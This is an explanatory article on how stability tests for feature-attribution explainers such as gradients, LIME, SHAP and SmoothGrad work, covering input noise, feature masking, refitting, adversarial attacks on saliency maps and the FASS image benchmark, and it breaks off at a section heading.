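# Choosing What an Explanation Should Withstand: Noise, Feature Masking and Retraining in Stability Tests

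## What a stability test measures

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a label. Many models are too complicated for anyone to tell from their inner workings why they produced an output, so researchers have built methods that summarize the reasons. A popular kind of explanation, called an attribution, gives each feature of the input (a symptom, a pixel, a sensor reading) a score for its part in one output. The method that produces the scores is called an explainer.

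If two nearly identical patients get the same diagnosis with quite different explanations, a doctor has some reason to doubt both explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed a way to measure this problem in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, and other researchers have since proposed many more. These measures track stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when a tester changes the input or the model in a specified way. The tester can add noise to the input, hide some of the features, or retrain the model on new data, and an explanation that stays the same in one of these tests can change greatly in another.

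### Three explainers on a small model

A model with two features is small enough to check by hand. Suppose the features are normally distributed and standardised (rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.99, as readings from two thermometers on the same wall might have. The quantity to predict is $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ plus random noise with variance 1. The correct model is then $f(x) = x_1 + 0.5x_2$, which outputs 1.5 at the input (1, 1).

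The simplest explainer is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) motivates it with a linear model, where the size of each weight is the natural measure of a feature's importance. A deep network has no fixed weight for each feature, so the paper takes the derivative of the output at a given image, which gives the weights of the best linear approximation near that image. For the two-feature model, the gradient is (1, 0.5) at every input.

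LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, only needs to query the model and doesn't use derivatives. It makes many variants of the input by switching parts of it off, collects the model's output for each, weights the variants by their closeness to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. In the paper's introductory example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

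On tabular data, LIME by default divides each feature into four bins with equal shares of the data and records only whether each feature of a variant falls in the same bin as the original. At (1, 1), both features lie in the top bin, which starts at about 0.67. If the weighting is broad enough that all variants count equally, a feature's score is the average output of variants inside that bin minus the average output of variants outside it. This works out to 1.69 for feature 1 and 0.85 for feature 2, the same two-to-one ratio as the gradient. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that for a linear model LIME's average coefficients are proportional to the gradient, though the factor depends on where the input lies. Their *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) finds the same proportionality for the default implementation.

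*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages these changes over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, each feature's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. At (1, 1) the scores are again 1 and 0.5, but only because both values are 1. At (2, 1) the SHAP scores are 2 and 0.5, while the gradient is still 1 and 0.5.

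These two features are strongly correlated, so the two versions of SHAP give them different scores. The interventional version ignores the correlation and keeps the scores 1 and 0.5. The conditional (or observational) version takes it into account, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that the short formula then fails. Learning that feature 1 equals 1 raises the expected output from 0 to 1.495, because feature 2 is then almost certainly close to 1 as well, and learning feature 2 afterwards adds only 0.005. In the opposite order, feature 2 adds 1.49 and feature 1 adds 0.01. Averaged over the two orders, the scores are about 0.753 and 0.748. Interventional scores credit what the model's formula uses, while conditional scores spread credit over features that carry the same information, and *True to the Model or True to the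 Data?* (2020) takes its title from this difference.

### The general test

To test stability, a researcher draws a change at random, recomputes the explanation, measures how far it has moved, and repeats. The average distance is the explanation drift. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, write it as

$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \Omega}\big[\,d\big(E(x),\, E(\tau(x))\big)\,\big].$$

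Here $E(x)$ is the explanation at input $x$, $\tau$ is one change, $\Omega$ is the perturbation distribution (the probability law that supplies the changes), and $d$ is a distance between two explanations. The set of changes that $\Omega$ can supply is the perturbation family. The notation suggests that $\tau$ always acts on the input, but Sengupta and colleagues also allow it to alter the feature structure, the model's parameters or the process that generates the data. When the model changes, the second explanation in the formula is the new model's explanation of the same input. (Their Explanation Reliability Index is this drift, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.)

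Some researchers take the worst case instead of the average. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest distance the explanation can move when the input moves by at most a radius $r$:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\Phi(f,y)-\Phi(f,x)\|,$$

where $\Phi(f,x)$ is the explanation of model $f$ at $x$. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divide the distance between the explanations by the distance between the inputs and search for the largest ratio. For the interventional SHAP scores of the two-feature model, average and worst case lie close together: a shift of length 0.1 in a random direction moves the scores by about 0.077 on average and by 0.1 at worst, when the whole shift falls on feature 1. On a neural network the gap can be far wider, since one bad direction is enough to set the maximum and may hardly touch the mean.

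A claim that an explanation is stable is incomplete unless it names the perturbation family, the perturbation distribution, the size of the changes, the distance, whatever the tester holds fixed, and the model or models involved. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of attack detection in networks of connected devices, is unusually explicit about most of these. Its test covers 100 observations, half of them attacks. It adds noise to nine continuous traffic statistics, scaling the noise for each to a hundredth of that statistic's interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values). The test accepts at most five of ten candidate changes per observation, and only those that preserve the predicted class and leave the model's confidence similar. It then compares explanations by the overlap of feature sets, the agreement of rankings, the angle between the two lists of scores,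 and the total change in the size of the scores.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, also keep only changes that leave the predicted class the same, but they point out that a network can reach the same class by a different internal route. They argue that an explanation should change when the route does, so they also divide the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal representation or in its raw output scores.

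*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) holds the input and the model fixed and varies only the explainer's random draws, with 50 runs for each data point. LIME samples new variants of the input on every run, so its scores change even when the input doesn't. In the main experiment, SHAP's scores were practically identical across runs on two of the four datasets. Adding noise to an input and rerunning LIME therefore measures the combined effect of the noise and LIME's own sampling, and separating the two requires repeated runs on the unchanged input.

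### Noise, refitting and masking on the same model

Under input noise, the gradient explanation of the two-feature model has zero drift at any noise level, because a linear model has the same coefficients everywhere. The SHAP scores move a little, and the LIME scores can jump. If feature 1 falls from 0.68 to 0.66 while feature 2 stays at 1, feature 1 crosses the edge of its bin, its LIME score drops from 1.69 to about 0.43, and feature 2 ranks first with 0.85. The jump comes from the position-dependent factor in Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, not from any change in the model. This is an unlucky input, though. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ran LIME and SHAP on a linear classifier, both gave fairly steady explanations, and the large swings appeared on a neural network.

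Refitting brings the opposite verdict on the gradient. In practice nobody has the correct model. An analyst has, say, 100 data points, and estimates the two coefficients by least squares. With a fresh sample of 100 points the estimates come out differently, and the variance of their difference is approximately

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)} = \frac{2 \times 1}{100 \times 0.01} = 2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $n$ the number of points and $\rho$ the correlation. The estimated difference therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.41 around its true value of 0.5, and it falls below zero in about 36% of samples. In those samples the gradient explanation puts feature 2 first. Two analysts with separate samples would disagree with each other about 46% of the time, not far from a coin toss.

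Their predictions would hardly differ. The two features almost always move together, so the data determine the sum of the coefficients precisely (the standard deviation is about 0.1) but their difference only loosely. At (1, 1), a model without an intercept outputs that sum, which stays near 1.5 from one sample to the next.

The effect also appears in real data. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports on 50 XGBoost models (ensembles of decision trees) trained on a breast cancer dataset with different random seeds. The perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped ranks in 48% of the comparisons. This figure is more striking because changing the seed is a milder intervention than drawing a new sample.

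Here too, whether an explanation counts as stable can depend on the choice of distance. The two conditional SHAP scores at (1, 1) differ by only a hundredth of the difference between the coefficients. Refitting the model reverses their order in 36% of samples, exactly as often as it reverses the gradient's, but the gap between the two scores is typically around 0.01. The scores are therefore badly unstable if we count reversals, but show almost no instability if we measure the size of the gap.

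Masking tests usually compare the model's decisions before and after the change, to learn whether the features an explanation names are enough to support the outcome. Suppose the correct model's decision is "yes" whenever its output exceeds 1.2. At (1, 1) the output is 1.5, so the decision is yes. If an explanation names only feature 1, a tester can check it by hiding feature 2 and putting a fill-in value in its place. With a fill-in value of zero, the feature's mean, the output drops to 1.0 and the decision changes to no. With 0.99, the value expected given feature 1, the output is 1.495 and the decision remains yes.

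Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Given that feature 1 equals 1, feature 2 has a standard deviation of only about 0.14, so zero lies about 7 standard deviations from the value that feature 1 predicts. The input (1, 0) is therefore off-distribution, and the thermometers would almost never produce it. The formula does produce the flip, but the flip has almost no bearing on the inputs the model will receive. The gradient is (1, 0.5) under either fill-in value, so a test that recomputed it after masking would find no drift.

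### Stable and useless

An explainer that ignores both the model and the input and always returns the scores 0.5 and 1 passes every drift test perfectly, because neither noise nor refitting on fresh samples changes its output. Yet it gets the order of the two features wrong. Yeh and colleagues point out more generally that the explanation that minimises max-sensitivity is a constant one, which they call vacuous. Sengupta and colleagues included a constant explainer in their experiments. Its drift was 0.0000, but the features it ranked highest had no predictive value (an $R^2$ of −0.0002, where 1 is perfect). The gradient multiplied by the input drifted by 0.14 under noise and reached an $R^2$ of 0.87.

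What the constant explainer lacks is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what the model actually uses. Yeh and colleagues measure its absence with a score called infidelity. They draw a perturbation $I$, use the explanation to predict how much the output will change, and average the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi(f,x) - (f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

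The gradient's infidelity on the two-feature model is zero, the best possible value. The constant explainer's infidelity depends on the perturbations. It is 0.5 if they move the two features independently, each with variance 1, but 0.005 if they preserve the correlation of 0.99, because reversed coefficients predict nearly the same outputs when the features move together. A faithfulness score, like a stability score, should therefore be reported with its perturbation distribution.

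A faithful explanation must sometimes be unstable. *ExSum* (2022) describes a decision tree that splits first on the second feature, and two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01. The inputs go down different branches, where the model probably uses quite different features, so a correct explanation has to change abruptly between them. *ExSum* concludes that robustness and correctness generally conflict.

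Making an explanation more stable can also make it more faithful to the model. Yeh and colleagues averaged explanations over small neighbourhoods of the input, and on images of handwritten digits this cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Some of the gradient's original variation was evidently noise that carried no information about the model. On ImageNet, a collection of natural photographs, infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24, and Yeh and colleagues claim a gain in faithfulness only for modest smoothing. With enough averaging, the explanation becomes nearly the same for every input.

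How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola distinguish an engineer, who wants an exact trace from output to input, including any quirks, from a scientist, who wants to understand the thing being modelled and needs explanations at least as stable as the model itself. An engineer inspecting one fitted two-feature model should get that model's coefficients, even if the model was fitted to one of the 36% of samples that reverse their order. For the scientist, that 36% means 100 data points are too few to settle which feature matters more.

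## Adding noise to the input

The simplest stability test adds random noise to the input and runs the explainer again. The tester picks a standard deviation $\sigma$ in the units of the features. Setting $\sigma = 0.1$ moves each value by about a tenth of its usual spread on standardised data, and by about a tenth of the range from black to white on an image with pixel values between 0 and 1. The tester then draws a noise vector $\delta$ from the Gaussian distribution $N(0, \sigma^2 I)$, explains $x+\delta$, and measures how far the scores have moved. The noise is independent for each feature. The average over many draws estimates the explanation drift.

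Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added noise to an image of a handwritten digit. The classifier's confidence barely changed, but the explanations changed considerably, most of all those from LIME and occlusion (a method that covers parts of the image and records how the output changes).

### How far the noise moves the input

A noise vector with $d$ independent entries has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ has a length of about 58, even though each pixel changes only modestly and a person would still recognise the picture. With ten standardised features, the same $\sigma$ gives a length of only about 0.47. Work on deliberate attacks commonly limits the change in any pixel to 2/255, which allows a length of at most about 3 on the colour image.

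Calling the noise "small" means little without a stated norm. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define their score over a ball of radius 0.1, but for convenience they search a box in which every feature can move by 0.1. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the corners of that box are 2.8 away from the original, 28 times the radius of the ball.

### Average drift and worst case

The gap between the average and the worst case also depends on the number of features. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the explanation, the matrix that records how fast each score changes as each feature changes. For a small enough step, $E(x+\delta)-E(x)\approx J\delta$. Since the noise entries are independent with variance $\sigma^2$,

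$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2 = \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(J^\top J) = \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2 ,$$

where $\|J\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The root-mean-square drift is therefore about $\sigma\|J\|_F$. Someone who picks the direction instead of drawing it will choose the one that $J$ stretches most. The stretching factor in that direction is the largest singular value $s_1$, so the worst case at radius $\epsilon$ is $\epsilon s_1$.

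For a fair comparison, both steps should have the same length, so $\epsilon = \sigma\sqrt{d}$. Then

$$\frac{\text{worst case}}{\text{root-mean-square drift}} = \frac{\sqrt{d}\,s_1}{\|J\|_F},$$

which is 1 if $J$ stretches every direction equally and $\sqrt{d}$ if it responds to one direction only. For the colour image, the worst case can be up to 388 times the typical drift.

The upper extreme occurs in quite ordinary models. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, analyse a network with a single layer, $f(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $H$ is a smooth function and $w$ the vector of weights. Its gradient explanation is $H'(\langle w,x\rangle)\,w$, and they prove that it moves by at most

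$$\sup_z|H''(z)|\;\|w\|^2\;\|x'-x\| .$$

The Jacobian here is $H''(\langle w,x\rangle)\,ww^\top$, so the explanation changes only when the input moves along $w$. A random noise vector is almost entirely perpendicular to $w$, so typical noise changes the explanation less than worst-case noise does, by the full factor of $\sqrt{d}$.

Bhusal and colleagues derive a similar bound for Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input and multiplies the result by the difference between them. That bound has an extra term that doesn't involve curvature, because the scores change with the input even when the model is linear. If the model is linear with equal weights, moving the input a given distance changes the scores by the same amount in every direction, and the ratio is 1. The gap between the average and worst case therefore depends on both the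 explainer and the model.

All of this assumes that the explanation is nearly linear over the length of the step, which is doubtful for a step of length 58. The assumption fails for the gradient of a network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged. The gradient of such a network's raw output is constant within each of many small regions and jumps at the boundaries between them. The explanation's Jacobian is therefore zero almost everywhere, yet noise that moves the input across a boundary can change the explanation a great deal.

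Random draws can badly underestimate the worst-case drift when the input has many features. Yeh and colleagues estimate max-sensitivity from random draws, and recommend the measure partly because it suits sampling. If the explanation changes along only one direction in the input space, the largest drift among 50 Gaussian draws is typically about 2.5 times the root-mean-square drift. On a table with ten features, the true maximum at that radius is 3.2 times the root-mean-square, so 50 draws come close. On the colour image it is 388 times, so the sampled maximum is much closer to an average than to the worst case. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead use a guided search with 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP because those are slow, but this also gives only a lower bound on the true maximum.

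### What the scores divide by

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's score is the local Lipschitz ratio,

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|y-x\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac{\|E(x)-E(y)\|_2}{\|x-y\|_2}.$$

Max-sensitivity uses the numerator without the division, so at radius $r$ it is at most $r$ times the ratio. The difference matters when an explanation jumps. If the scores change by 1 across a boundary 0.001 from the input, the ratio is about 1,000, while max-sensitivity is only 1.

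Both scores depend on the scale of the explanation. An explainer that reports a tenth of the gradient gets a tenth of the gradient's instability, although it carries the same information. The relative scores of Agarwal and colleagues (the authors of *Rethinking Stability*) remove this effect by using percentage changes:

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\|\dfrac{E(x)-E(x')}{E(x)}\right\|_p}{\max\big(D(x,x'),\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

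The division in the numerator is feature by feature, the maximum runs over noisy neighbours $x'$ with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. High values mean low stability. The three versions differ in $D$:

| Score | Change in the explanation | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Max-sensitivity | absolute | nothing |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | absolute | absolute change in the input |
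| Relative input stability | percentage | percentage change in the input |
| Relative representation stability | percentage | percentage change in a hidden layer |
| Relative output stability | percentage | absolute change in the raw output scores |

Switching from absolute to percentage changes can change how explainers rank simply because their scores differ in size. It also gives great weight to features that hardly matter. A rise from 0.001 to 0.002 is a 100% change, the same as a rise from 1 to 2.

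The choice of $D$ affects the ranking of explainers less directly. $D$ is the same for every explainer at any one neighbour, so it cannot reorder them there, but it helps determine which neighbour gives the maximum. Suppose two neighbours are both 10% away from the input, and the model's output changes by 0.1 at the first and by 1 at the second. Explainer A's explanation changes by 10% at the first and 60% at the second, and explainer B's by 30% and 40%. Relative input stability gives A a score of 6 and B a score of 4, so B looks more stable. Relative output stability gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 3, so A looks more stable. A does better on the second measure because its explanation changes mainly where the model's output changes, and that measure divides by the change in output.

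Agarwal and colleagues compared six explainers and a random control on three datasets (credit risk, bail and income). They used 100 test points per dataset and 50 noisy neighbours per point. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on the representation and output scores, by 12.7% on average.

In Bhusal and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, whether adversarial training made explanations more stable depended on the score used. Adversarially trained networks learn from images altered to raise their error. Under Gaussian noise that kept the predicted class, their explanations were more stable than those of ordinary networks when measured by structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. They were less stable when measured by relative output stability, for which higher values are worse. For the plain gradient, adversarial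 training raised this score from 11.03 to 13.12 on pictures of clothing and from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can make explanations fluctuate even when the output barely changes. But under this formula, adversarial training may also raise the score in two other ways, even if the explanation moves no further than before. It is meant to stop the output from reacting to small changes, which shrinks the denominator. It also made the explanations sparser, with more attribution scores near zero, where percentage changes become very large. The numerator and denominator should therefore be reported separately here.

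### Deliberate attacks

Random noise rarely moves an input in the direction that changes its explanation most, but an attacker can search for that direction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, credits Ghorbani and colleagues with first demonstrating, in 2019, that minor changes to an image can cause large changes in the map of important pixels. Dombrowski and colleagues then showed that an attacker can make the explanation match a picture of the attacker's choice while the model's prediction stays the same. These results established that changing an input in some directions greatly alters its explanation, but they left open how common those directions are.

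Later attacks extend to tabular data. *Manipulating SHAP via Adversarial Data Perturbations* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2022) presents an algorithm that manipulates SHAP scores by perturbing the data, without access to the model's internals. Baniecki and Biecek tested it on healthcare and finance prediction tasks.

Repetto and colleagues attacked eight networks and ten explainers, using skin, retina and chest images. Their attack finds the pixels with the highest scores in the original explanation, then changes the image to lower those scores, taking up to 100 gradient steps. It accepts only images that keep the same predicted class and changes no pixel value by more than 2/255. The total change to the image is at most about a twentieth as long, as a vector, as Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.15$.

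Even so, the plain gradient's maps changed a lot. On the skin images, the structural similarity between the maps before and after the attack was 0.27 to 0.33 across four convolutional networks, where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad's maps scored 0.62 to 0.84. On vision transformers, a newer type of image network, the maps from an explainer called AttnLRP often changed even less. For the standard version of the network, their similarity was 0.95 on the skin images and above 0.99 on the retina images, but for another transformer on chest images, the similarity was only 0.53. The fragility that the early attacks revealed is therefore real, but its extent varies widely with the combination of explainer and network.

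The result also depends on how the distance between maps is measured. Repetto and colleagues designed a measure that slightly blurs both maps before comparing them, so that a shift of importance to a neighbouring pixel counts as only a small difference. On this measure, the plain gradient scored 0.75 on one of the convolutional networks, close to SmoothGrad's 0.78, and slightly higher than SmoothGrad on another (0.70 against 0.67). Much of the damage to the gradient's maps seems to have been importance moving between nearby pixels within roughly the same regions.

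A failed attack doesn't prove that an explanation is safe, since a longer or better search might succeed. SmoothGrad may be especially hard to attack this way because its random sampling makes the attacker's gradients noisy. Showing that no change up to a given size would succeed requires a proof, called a certificate.

### Explainers that already average over noise

SmoothGrad's good results under Gaussian noise have a partly mechanical cause. Its ideal output, with unlimited sampling, is

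$$SG(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim N(x,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(a)\big],$$

so it averages over the same kind of noise that the test applies. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a simplified LIME has the same ideal output. Their version, C-LIME, draws Gaussian variants of the input, weights them equally, skips the division into bins and fits a linear model. With the same Gaussian, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both converge to $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the noise.

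They also state that this common explanation has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$, where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the largest gradient of the model. This bound looks slightly too small. For $f(x)=|x|$, whose slope is always 1 or −1, the smoothed gradient is $2\Phi(x/\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At zero it rises at a rate of $0.80/\sigma$, which exceeds the bound of $0.5/\sigma$. Rounding off the kink a little doesn't change this. The dependence on $\sigma$ is right, though, so the more widely an explainer averages, the more stable its ideal output becomes.

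The same function shows how much the match between the two kinds of noise matters. Take an input just above zero. The plain gradient there is 1, and test noise of any size flips it to −1 in half the draws, for an average drift of 1. For SmoothGrad, the average drift works out to

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\sigma_{\text{test}}}{\sigma_{\text{explainer}}} .$$

If SmoothGrad's noise is a tenth as wide as the test noise, the drift is 0.94, hardly better than the plain gradient. With equal widths it is 0.50, and with SmoothGrad's noise ten times as wide it is 0.06. A tester can therefore make SmoothGrad look nearly as unstable as the plain gradient, or almost perfectly stable, without changing the model.

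In its comparison, *Rethinking Stability* used test noise of $N(x, 0.05)$ and ran both SmoothGrad and LIME with a standard deviation of 0.05. (The notation doesn't make clear whether the test's 0.05 is a variance or a standard deviation.) This set-up probably explains part of SmoothGrad's lead, but not all of it, because SmoothGrad also did well against Repetto and colleagues' attacks, which don't use Gaussian noise. Running the test at several noise widths, and with at least one kind of change that the explainer doesn't average over, would help show how much of the lead comes from the set-up.

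Averaging can also obscure the slope at the input itself. At $x = 0.05$ the slope of $|x|$ is exactly 1, but SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 1 gives 0.04. That value is correct as an average over the wider neighbourhood but describes the function poorly at that input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, identifies the real conflict as one between fidelity at the point and fidelity averaged over its surroundings.

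### Explainers that vary with no noise at all

For explainers that draw random samples, such as LIME and sampled versions of SHAP, the drift between repeated runs on the unchanged input serves as a no-change control. Let $m(x)$ be the explainer's average output at $x$ over its own draws, and $v(x)$ the variance of that output, summed over the features. For two independent runs,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|E_1(x)-E_2(x+\delta)\|^2 = \|m(x)-m(x+\delta)\|^2 + v(x) + v(x+\delta),$$

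while the control gives $2v(x)$. If the sampling variance is about the same at both inputs, subtracting the control leaves the movement that the input noise really caused. A root-mean-square drift of 0.50 with a control of 0.40, for example, leaves only 0.30, because $0.25 - 0.16 = 0.09$.

Repeat runs on unchanged inputs matter most as a control for the local Lipschitz ratio. As $y$ approaches $x$, the denominator goes to zero but the sampling noise in the numerator does not. If LIME's scores differ by 0.1 between runs, a neighbour at distance 0.001 gives a ratio of 100, and a closer neighbour gives a larger one. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found LIME and SHAP more unstable than gradient-based explainers on this ratio, but reported no repeat runs on unchanged inputs. Sampling noise may account for some of that gap, particularly for LIME.

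SmoothGrad and C-LIME have identical ideal outputs, so any difference in their measured stability must come from sampling. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues derive how many draws each method needs to get close to the ideal. The number grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, and slightly faster than the number of features for C-LIME. For both methods, halving the error takes four times as many draws. In the paper's experiments, both needed far fewer draws than the theory requires, and SmoothGrad needed fewer than C-LIME. Narrower noise also made the methods stable with fewer draws, although the ideal explanation is more stable with wider noise. Widening the noise can therefore make an explainer less stable when it uses few draws.

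Conti and colleagues turned the no-change control into a measure of stability. They estimate a distribution for each feature's score from repeated runs and count how many top-ranked features have distributions that barely overlap. On a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees), LIME matched or beat SHAP's count on none of the inputs in two datasets, on 36% in a third and on 16% in the fourth. A low count doesn't always mean the explainer is at fault, because a little sampling noise will swap the ranks of two features that matter almost equally. The set of top features can be more reliable than their order. On customer cancellation data, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest for about 60% of inputs, but its top four were for only about 30%.

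Conti and colleagues attribute SHAP's near-identical scores on two of the datasets to the large number of samples they used. But *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the disagreement between SHAP explanations with the disagreement that random rankings would produce, and found that conflicting explanations of the same prediction were widespread, even where the model was very confident. A stability test therefore still needs a control run with the settings it will use, despite SHAP's reputation for repeatability.

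### Shuffled values, medians and dependent features

Gaussian noise is one of many ways to disturb tabular data. In *Towards Quality Measures for xAI algorithms* (2024), Pawlicki tested SHAP on four datasets with three types of noise, each at four strengths. According to Conti and colleagues' summary, these were shuffling values at random, replacing random values with the median, and adding Gaussian noise. Shuffling affected SHAP's stability more, and the results differed between datasets.

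The size of the changes alone could produce this ranking. If a feature is standardised with a median of zero and shuffling replaces its value with another record's, the root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$, the typical difference between two independent records. The root-mean-square change is 1 for replacement with the median and $\sigma$, which might be 0.1, for Gaussian noise. For a linear model, interventional SHAP scores move in proportion to the features, so shuffling would move them 1.4 times as far as median replacement and 14 times as far as the noise. A test would have to match the three changes in size to show that shuffling is harmful in itself.

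All three changes also ignore the other features. Two readings with a correlation of 0.99, like the thermometers earlier, normally differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. Independent noise with $\sigma = 0.15$ adds a difference of about 0.21, so noise that looks small for each feature can create a combination that is rare in the data. The explainer is then describing the model in a region with few training examples, and any instability may be specific to that region.

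One remedy is to draw the noise from $N(0, \sigma^2\Sigma)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the data. The root-mean-square drift becomes $\sigma\|J\Sigma^{1/2}\|_F$, which gives little weight to directions in which the data hardly vary. This test is more realistic, but it will miss an explanation that is unstable only in those directions. A tester worried about faulty sensors might still prefer independent noise, because a broken thermometer's errors don't follow the correlations in the data.

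Categories are harder to perturb, since adding 0.05 to a person's occupation has no meaning. In *Rethinking Stability*, Agarwal and colleagues replace each binary value with a random draw that equals 1 with probability 0.03, and explain that the small probability keeps most values unchanged. Taken literally, this would turn nearly every 1 into a 0, so they probably mean that each value flips with probability 0.03.

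Flipping can still produce invalid inputs when several binary features encode one category. If ten columns stand for ten occupations, exactly one of them should be 1. Flipping each column independently with probability 0.03 leaves all ten unchanged in about 74% of draws. About 98% of the remaining draws produce a person with no occupation or more than one. Redrawing the whole category at once avoids this, but if it ignores age, it can still produce inconsistent combinations, such as a ten-year-old who is retired.

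For the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, which consist of categorical variables, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compute the Lipschitz ratio only between real records in a test set of about 600. This avoids artificial people, but the number of comparisons for each person depends on how many similar records the test set contains. The radius also has to be chosen carefully, because two records that differ in a single 0/1 feature are a full unit apart. Someone with an unusual record may have no neighbour within the radius, and the test then cannot assess that person's explanation.

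## Natural image changes and keeping the prediction fixed

Photographs given to a model are often tilted, off-centre, overexposed or heavily compressed, and a stability test can use these changes instead of noise. They often change the model's prediction too, and then a changed explanation may not be the explainer's fault. An attribution describes one output, usually the score of the class that the model ranks highest. If a classifier labels a photograph "cat" and its tilted copy "dog", one map marks the evidence for a cat and the other the evidence for a dog, so the maps should differ. A drift score would still penalise the explainer for the difference, although the classifier caused it.

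The usual remedy is to compare explanations only where the predicted class stays the same. The share of perturbed inputs that pass this filter is the retention rate. Agarwal and colleagues and Repetto and colleagues had already filtered this way, and *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) also reported how many pairs the filter discards. A tester could instead explain the "cat" score in both images, but the evidence for a cat is presumably weaker in the tilted copy, so even a faithful map may change.

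### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

The suite, called FASS, covers about 70,000 images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO. The COCO images show everyday scenes that usually contain several objects. FASS tests three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) and one vision transformer (ViT-B/16), all pretrained on ImageNet. The explainers are Integrated Gradients, LIME, GradientSHAP (which estimates SHAP scores from gradients) and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by its gradient, adds them up and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

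Each image undergoes five changes, each at a single strength:

- a rotation of 15 degrees, as from a handheld camera
- a sideways shift of 20 pixels, as from an imprecise object detector
- a brightness increase of 50%
- Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.15$, to imitate a sensor in low light
- JPEG compression at quality 40

Rotation and shifting expose empty areas, which the test fills with black.

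For pairs that keep the predicted class, FASS computes three similarities. Structural similarity, $S$, compares local patterns in the two maps. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho_s$, compares the order of all the scores. The Jaccard index, $J$, is the overlap of the 100 highest scores in each map, out of 150,528. The composite score is

$$\text{FASS} = \frac{1}{3}\left(S + \frac{\rho_s + 1}{2} + J\right).$$

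The composite, averaged over all explainers except LIME, was 0.497 for geometric changes (rotation and shifting), 0.557 for photometric changes (brightness and noise) and 0.576 for compression. Grad-CAM had the highest average on every dataset, with 0.722 on ImageNet, 0.717 on CIFAR-10 and 0.671 on COCO. Integrated Gradients came next with 0.457, 0.540 and 0.444, slightly ahead of GradientSHAP, and LIME came last.

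A random order scores 0.5 on the rescaled rank measure, so these numbers are easy to misread. Integrated Gradients scored 0.603 on ImageNet, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.21. Its Jaccard index of 0.060 means the two maps typically shared about 11 of their 100 highest scores. Grad-CAM's rank correlation was 0.93, but even its maps shared only about 48 of their 100 highest scores.

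### The retention tables

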